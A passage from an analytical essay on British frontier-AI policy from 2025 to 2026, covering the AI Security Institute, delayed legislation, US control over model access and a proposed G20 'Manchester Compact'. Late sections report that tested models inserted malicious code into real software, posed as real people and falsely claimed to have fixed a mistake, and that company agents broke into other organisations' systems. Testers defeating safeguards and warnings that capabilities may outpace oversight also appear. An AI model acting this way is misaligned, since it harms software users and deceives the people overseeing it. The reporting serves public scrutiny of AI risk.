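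John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on other people's work without a licence risks being sued by the owners, but is not forbidden to train it. A larger problem with the argument is that the models that worry the British institute come mostly from California, and British copyright law has little power over training there. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. A rule about who may build a model in Britain would do little to make an American model safer for users in Britain.

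Parliament kept pressing for legislation, and in September 2026 its Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with duties in proportion to the risk. Ministers replied on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing regulators, much as Conservative ministers had in 2023. Ten days later Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before a British law.

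Over two years, ministers cited growth, copyright and the need for international agreement as reasons for the lack of a bill, while people around them cited Trump. Because the reasons kept changing while the decision stayed the same, they were probably not the whole story. Fear of annoying the American companies, which supply both the models and much of the investment, would explain the whole period, including the months before Trump took office in January 2025. A simpler explanation, which would also cover the whole period, is that a frontier AI law was never a high priority for Labour.

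### The Tech Prosperity Deal

In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum that would have brought their technology policies much closer together. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, writes that the deal covered nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, exports of data centres and models, aligned policy and shared AI standards. It also provided for the two AI institutes to keep working together, so the Trump administration evidently valued their partnership. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and others announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal.

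The deal soon stalled. Washington wanted changes to British rules on food imports and online safety, and an end to the Digital Services Tax, a 2% tax on what search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax applies only to firms with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and £25 million from Britain, so American companies pay much of it. Talks resumed in February 2026 without agreement on the tax or online safety. Companies have abandoned some of the promised investments, and Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

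Starmer's government came close to cutting the tax in return for lower tariffs but kept it. Burnham's government has said it is willing to "discuss" the tax, and campaigners fear it will give the tax up for a trade deal. It had not done so by late October 2026, after almost two years of threats.

So the British government can resist pressure from Washington, at least when it has something to lose. The tax brings in money, and the Online Safety Act is already law, with regulators to enforce it and a public that expects them to. The frontier AI bill was still unpublished and had no such support, so ministers could drop it without taking anything away from anyone. Kirkwood asks whether ministers will trade away their powers over technology for closer ties with Washington, but they had not yet created those powers for frontier AI.

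### Money and "middle powers"

The British institute kept growing under Labour, while its American counterpart's budget stayed at about an eighth of the British one. In the Budget of November 2026, ministers allocated another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of this will go to the institute. Still, the extra spending on testing suggests that Britain is not following the American administration, which spends much less on it.

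In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other governments became interested after the institute's tests showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall insisted that the plan did not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States.

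Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also argued in October that middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. But what Britain can offer these countries depends on American companies. Countries such as France and Canada want the institute's experience of testing the newest models, which it has because companies in San Francisco give it access. Britain can use that experience to build a group without the United States only as long as those companies keep cooperating.

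### The institute's letter and Burnham's evidence

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. The next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other committees, and then published it. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who questioned him, posted the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), and the transcript lets readers distinguish the directors' words from Burnham's.

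De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI might eventually build better AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with much uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". In a passage quoted by The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they added that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be good enough for much more capable systems.

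Burnham was rather less cautious. The prime minister said that self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". News reports attributed this view to the institute, but in the transcript it is his own comment on the passage he had just read. His office wrote of a "dangerous tipping point". He also said several times that he did not want to alarm anyone and that AI could do a great deal of good.

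According to a source in Politico's reporting, relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the willing" for AI), Burnham had asked the institute to set out its strongest concerns in time for the hearing. Some officials suspected that he just needed news to offer the MPs, though his allies denied it. The timing of the letter is therefore poor evidence of a sudden discovery. Its contents are better evidence, since the directors hedged nearly every claim even though they knew the prime minister wanted a strong letter.

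Burnham admitted to MPs that he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. An official told Politico that Burnham hadn't cared about AI at all when he took office. The people who reportedly persuaded him included Mark Carney and Emmanuel Macron, the leaders of Canada and France, as well as British ministers, intelligence officials and King Charles, but no American officials.

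A cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in the week before the hearing seems to have settled the matter. It forced some services offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not identified them. He also said that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, and organisations may have been looking harder for AI by then. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Tom Ough of UnHerd gives Burnham some credit for changing his mind but thinks the delay reflects badly on him.

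American companies also played a part. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. He told MPs that people in the laboratories had said "intervention is needed" and that "even they are becoming worried". On the day of the hearing, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. Sunak had also met AI executives shortly before he took up extreme risk in 2023. Burnham, who belongs to the rival party, credited Sunak in front of the committee with founding the institute.

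### The Manchester Compact

Burnham had first announced a plan for international action in September, three weeks after the White House signalled that it wanted no new international bodies for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he would use Britain's year chairing the G20 to seek a global agreement, with Britain acting as an honest broker. Kendall says ministers were discussing the idea before Burnham took office.

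He gave more detail in November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the goal is a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts check how developers manage the risks;
- the technology serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

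Burnham wants leaders to agree the compact at their summit in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit's dates as 27 and 28 November 2027. He told MPs that the world could not wait that long to act. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is to publish proposals for technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

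Byrne told Burnham that his four principles echoed a report that Byrne's committee had published two weeks earlier. They also resemble the proposals for legislation in an essay Amodei published that month, which included testing, auditing and independent evaluators. Amodei's boldest proposal was for measures to manage the pace of frontier development. If Burnham borrowed from Anthropic, he left that proposal out, since none of his principles would slow development.

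He was careful with Trump. He told the committee that the world lacked "the guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase", though Trump had just dismissed the need for them and British officials had been using the word for years. It appears in a government paper on digital regulation from July 2021.

The plan may achieve little. British officials do not expect a separate AI session in Miami, where Trump is hosting, and hope to make progress in private conversations instead. Politico's sources describe two stages, beginning with technical standards that the companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, if at all, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. One Labour MP called the British approach a mess and said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted. Burnham's team had reportedly put the four principles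 together over the weekend before the hearing, and Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thought they needed much more work.

Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and he asked whether the laboratories would really accept the principles. Burnham replied that the principles had come out of his conversations with them. That is an encouraging sign of their attitude, but it doesn't oblige them to disclose anything.

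### Five indicators, before and after

The table scores each of five parts of British policy as moving towards Washington's position, away from it, or neither. The scores are judgements, and the parts are not equally important.

| Indicator | Before January 2025 | During 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute: **towards** | Same name, while Washington adopts "Super Intelligence": **no move** |
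| Funding | £100 million until 2030 | A reported £240 million: **away** | About £66 million a year, with more money for testing in the Budget: **away** |
| Risks named | Misuse, loss of control, effects on society including bias | Weapons, hacking, fraud and child abuse, with no focus on bias: **towards** | AI that advances faster than people can control it: **away** |
| Readiness to legislate | Labour promises binding rules | Ministers postpone the bill: **towards** | International principles first, no timetable: **no move** |
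| International stance | Hosts or co-hosts two safety summits | Refuses to sign in Paris, signs the Tech Prosperity Deal: **towards** | Seeks a G20 compact that Washington may well resist: **away** |

Four of the five moved towards Washington in 2025. None moved closer in 2026, and three moved away. It now looks much less likely that Britain was following the new administration, though that was a reasonable conclusion at the end of 2025. Britain proposed an international agreement in 2026, while the White House was opposing new international bodies more openly than before.

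Most of what Britain conceded in 2025 also cost little or could be reversed. Renaming the institute and withholding a signature cost the Treasury nothing, and a later government could publish the postponed bill. The institute kept its staff and money, which are harder to replace. Britain's acts of independence should be judged the same way, and so far the Manchester Compact consists of four principles and a date. The funding is the only one of the five where Britain has spent much to differ from Washington.

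The pattern best fits a policy that had become Britain's own by 2025, whatever its origins. Two Labour prime ministers kept an institution that a Conservative had founded, and the second changed his mind after a cyber-attack at home and warnings from his own officials. Some of the same people also stayed involved. De Zoete, who signed the letter to Burnham, had advised Sunak on AI, and Clifford worked for both parties' governments. The same continuity would be expected if a single community had shaped policy in both countries, and these events are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

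The companies' influence is harder to rule out than the White House's. Britain put off its bill when the companies had little interest in regulation, and it raised the alarm when their leaders did. The institute gave much the same warning in the same week, so it is impossible to tell whether Burnham was responding to the institute or the companies. A frontier AI rule that ministers imposed despite the companies' opposition would be better evidence of British independence from them, but there had been none by December 2026.

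## Who controls British access to American models

The British institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to hand it over. Most of the models it wants to see belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it also needs the US government not to object. According to unnamed officials in both countries, the US government objected in September 2026.

### Access by agreement

Sunak chose to rely on voluntary agreements. In October 2023 he declined to rush into regulation, arguing that it was hard to write sensible laws for a technology people did not yet fully understand, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*.

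Labour kept the arrangement. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This principle is little help with a model that nobody in Britain can use yet, though it makes sense for a hospital that buys diagnostic software, because the hospital already has a regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* adds that Britain's regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block a release they consider too dangerous.

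Ministers tried to make access more dependable by signing more agreements. In October 2025 Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament that memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere were meant to ensure "resilient access" to their technology. The 2024 memorandum with the US government gave Britain no claim on any model, since it provided for sharing information only as far as laws and contracts allowed.

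For a while this worked well. Kanishka Narayan, later the AI minister, said in a written answer that the institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. That month it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to the New York Times article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In May a minister described it as one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief. In August Narayan called such access "really, really unique" outside the United States and said he would consider compulsory testing if it became necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*.

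### Bletchley's promises and the complaints of 2024

On the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, governments and leading companies agreed to cooperate on testing new models. The UK government said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would test new types of frontier AI "before and after they are released", and that companies including Google DeepMind had agreed to work with it. This was a statement of support for testing, and no company had committed to deliver a particular model by a particular date.

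In April 2024, two months after the institute said it had begun testing models before release, Politico reported that most of the leading companies were still not giving it their models in time. The House of Commons (2024) science committee said in its May report, *Governance of AI*, that it was worried by reports that some developers' models had been unavailable for testing before release. It asked the next government to name any company that had refused access and to publish the company's reasons.

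The institute could not easily settle the matter itself, because a company it named in public might be less willing to cooperate next time. Access improved, and by the autumn of 2024 both Anthropic and OpenAI were letting it test models before release. But the complaints came about eight months before Trump returned to office, so the companies could evidently limit British access without help from Washington.

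### Warnings in the summer of 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed export restrictions that barred foreign nationals, even those working for American AI companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* ("Anthropic denied Britain access to its new AI model"), which relays a *Financial Times* report, says officials acted after finding a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

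A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the British institute had seen both models before their release, according to Westminster Brief. The restrictions were therefore a bigger immediate problem for British users than for British testers. But if the American government could cut off foreigners' access to a released model, it could presumably also deny them access to an unreleased one. In July, British lawmakers warned that the country's AI strategy depended on models under American control, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). By August the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government, had reportedly ordered an urgent assessment of what would happen if Britain lost access.

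### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The main events of the dispute were as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic announces Mythos 5.1, for American organisations only | Anthropic's announcement |
| Same week | The British institute tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release | Cabinet Office statement |
| 9 September | The press reports that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 | Unnamed British officials |
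| Later in September | Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, writes that nobody outside the US has the model | Published letter to a Commons committee |
| 22 September | OpenAI and Anthropic launch more new models | The companies' announcements |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from Britain | Unnamed sources, including a senior US official |
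| 25 September | Bloomberg confirms Politico's report | Unnamed British official |
| 11 October | The *Telegraph* reports that Washington has reversed its decision | Newspaper report |
| 12 October | Narayan says the institute is testing the latest models | Speech and interviews |

Nobody disputes that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes de Zoete's letter to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee. Byrne had complained to de Zoete in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that the institute took almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting.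 Byrne's letter did not mention Mythos.

De Zoete's account suggests a general rule that would have excluded the institute regardless of its relations with Anthropic, though much of the coverage made the exclusion sound like a decision about Britain. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had "declined to submit" the model to the institute. Anthropic also released Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model but stricter safeguards on biology and hacking. British testers could study that version, but they would have had to get past the safeguards to find out what the underlying model could do.

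Anthropic's reasons are less certain. The company said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more partners access as soon as possible. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays the *Financial Times*'s report of concern in Whitehall and inside the institute. Some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but had no confirmation as of 9 September. Two weeks later, Politico made the suspicion more plausible by attributing the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, and treating Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was complying. Anthropic declined to comment.

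The evidence that the White House made the request is fairly good, although no source has been named. A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried. The two officials worked for governments with different interests, and the British official was confirming something embarrassing to the British government. The reports describe a request, whereas the June restrictions were legally binding. If the companies complied, they may have done so because they remembered those restrictions.

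The American official said that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", but Bloomberg called the request a change of policy, and only about three weeks earlier the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The official could still be right if American reviewers saw Astra first and finished quickly. Otherwise the policy was newer than the official claimed, or the government had not applied it consistently.

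Kelly identifies the models in the request as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic and OpenAI had launched all three before Politico published its story. If the companies complied with the request, the British institute had already missed its chance to test those models before release.

### How ministers responded

British ministers avoided a public quarrel. On 9 September Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about the reports on Mythos 5.1. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The Cabinet Office emphasised that the institute had tested Astra the week before. After Politico's story, the government said the institute "continues to work closely with the US government".

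Politico's story came at an awkward time for Burnham. Two days earlier he had met Trump in New York, during a trip where he promoted the institute and an international agreement on AI. Britain will find it harder to act as an honest broker between countries if one of them can decide which models the institute can access.

On 12 October Narayan said the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, called this a reversal of American policy and a win for Burnham. The *Telegraph* attributed the change to Narayan's lobbying, but Narayan attributed it to a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers had talked to technology executives.

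Narayan's statement was narrower than the headlines. He said that Britain had worked with Washington "to retain access", and The Indian Express, carrying a Reuters report, noted that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss. The one model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, is Google's, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement is good evidence that the institute had at least one important new model by 12 October, but it doesn't show that the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

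Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the *Telegraph*'s, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. Narayan's speech came 41 days after the announcement of Mythos 5.1. Either delay matters for this kind of work. In April the institute published its findings on the first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it, while security experts were still deciding how worried to be.

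When asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models.

### Proposed powers over foreign developers

A week after Narayan's speech, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services such as energy, water and transport. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. The government could inspect a company, test its systems, require it to run its own tests, and sanction it if it refused.

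The clause would reach foreign developers through their British customers. The Bill covers certain "critical suppliers" to essential services. On Smith's reading, if an energy company uses an American model to help run its network, or builds its own system on a model it has downloaded, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if it had no office in Britain.

Smith opposes the clause and may be reading it broadly. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government describes the amendment more narrowly, as a way to understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from happening again. The government also wants to limit information sharing with other countries to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes. The United States belongs to the Five Eyes, so information that Britain obtained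 from an American company could still reach the US government.

The clause came late in the Bill's passage. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reported that the Bill was at report stage in the House of Lords, the last point at which peers usually make substantial changes. Lord Tarassenko had already proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise the government's version. In late October the clause was still a proposal, and even after the Bill becomes law, ministers will have to consult the industry and make secondary legislation. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still wrote that the institute had no legal power to make a company share a model.

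The clause might not have helped in September anyway. If the government has power over a developer only through its British customers, it may have no power over a model that has no British customers yet. The Bill is also about cyber security, so it might not cover a model that was dangerous mainly because it contained a lot of information about biological viruses. And if Britain ordered an American company to hand over a model that American law forbade it to export, the company would have to break one country's law, and would probably break Britain's.

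Smith is more worried that developers will avoid Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. She attributes this to regulation, which may be part of the explanation. But British rules did not cause the trouble in September. Britain has no law on frontier AI, and it had to wait for models because of a decision in Washington.

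Byrne's committee proposed a broader solution in November. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten weaknesses the committee found in British safeguards. The committee wants a separate regulator that could verify developers' safety claims, pause risky training and block deployment. The institute would give ministers technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept. This division of roles could help the institute, because a company may speak more freely to researchers who can't stop it from launching a product.

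### Does dependence limit what Britain says?

Events in September 2026 showed that Britain depends on others' permission to examine American models, which leaves it unable to judge the models it has not seen. It would be more serious if Britain softened its findings to keep its access, because its warnings and reassurances would then partly reflect what companies or Washington wanted to hear. That fear was also behind the charge of capture in 2023.

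Some of the institute's practices fit the second problem. By January 2026 it had published detailed evaluations of only two named models and reported on another 22 without naming them, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. In 1.8 million attempts to make the unnamed models misbehave, testers recorded more than 62,000 harmful responses, about one for every 29 attempts. Every model failed at least some of the time, but readers could not tell whose safeguards were worst, which is what a customer or rival would most like to know.

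Mint's *AI oversight* adds that the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and that many privately want more government intervention. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because civil servants often can't publish their opinions, and testers have good reason not to disclose a method that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon.

The institute has nevertheless published findings that are unflattering to developers. In May 2026 its staff told reporters that they had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Claude and Gemini. Companies may tolerate such findings fairly easily, since they get free help fixing the problems. Findings about dangerous abilities can even be good publicity. When the institute confirmed that Mythos was unusually good at hacking,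 it supported Anthropic's reason for restricting the model.

The report of August 2026 is a better test. The institute found that models including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to insert malicious code into real software, and had posed as real people to do it. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* describes one model that claimed to have corrected its mistake when it had not. According to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* ("Anthropic closed the door on Britain"), Anthropic answered that the model's safeguards had been deliberately removed for the test and that it had been given internet access. The institute had still embarrassed the companies by naming their models. As Kelly points out in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the embarrassment would have been greater if Anthropic had not recently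 admitted that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

Less than a month later, Anthropic gave its next Mythos model only to American organisations. The American government's wish to go first fits the facts better than punishment for the report does. OpenAI's model appeared in the same report, yet OpenAI gave the institute Astra before release. Anthropic also excluded every other organisation outside the United States, though none of them had written the report. The episode could still make British officials more cautious, since they had to wonder for a while whether they had caused it.

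There are fewer examples of the institute contradicting Washington. Its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 suited the American government well. But the letter that de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham in November warned that AI might advance faster than people could control it, and Trump had called such fears a hoax. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, according to the Prime Minister's Office, and used it to support his plan for a G20 agreement. Britain had reportedly regained access to American models seven weeks earlier, and ministers knew how easily they could lose it again. Publishing the letter despite that risk suggests they were not willing to withhold warnings to keep access.

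The companies had less reason to mind the letter, since several of their leaders were saying similar things. A harder test would come if the institute publicly told a company to delay a profitable model and explained why. It has published nothing like that under its own name, and in its joint reports of 2024 it declined to say whether a model was fit for release. It may hold back because it depends on the companies, or because it takes the sensible view that testers should leave such decisions to ministers.

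The published findings suggest that neither developers nor Washington can veto what Britain says about risk, though the institute could have softened or shelved other findings without outsiders knowing. Ministers' statements about access show Britain's dependence more clearly. They would not publicly confirm that Britain had lost access, and they did not criticise those who had reportedly taken it away.

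### What Britain could learn without access

If the companies stopped cooperating, the institute could still test models that anyone can download. The two Chinese models it studied in July 2026 were four to seven months behind the leaders, and by its February estimate the length of cyber task AI could complete was doubling at least every five months. A lag of *m* months then puts a model behind by a factor of about

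2^(*m*/5),

or 1.7 for four months and 2.6 for seven. An institute with only downloadable models would be studying systems that could manage hacking tasks roughly 40% to 60% as long as those the best models could manage. It would still know a good deal about where the technology was heading, but it would often be late with a warning about a particular danger.

Other evidence would be harder to replace. The November letter relied partly on the claim that AI was speeding up the companies' own development work. Nobody can check that by downloading a model, because most of the evidence is inside the companies. British concern about machines that improve themselves predates these companies and doesn't depend on them, but people in Britain would need information from the companies to find out whether AI is now contributing to its own development.
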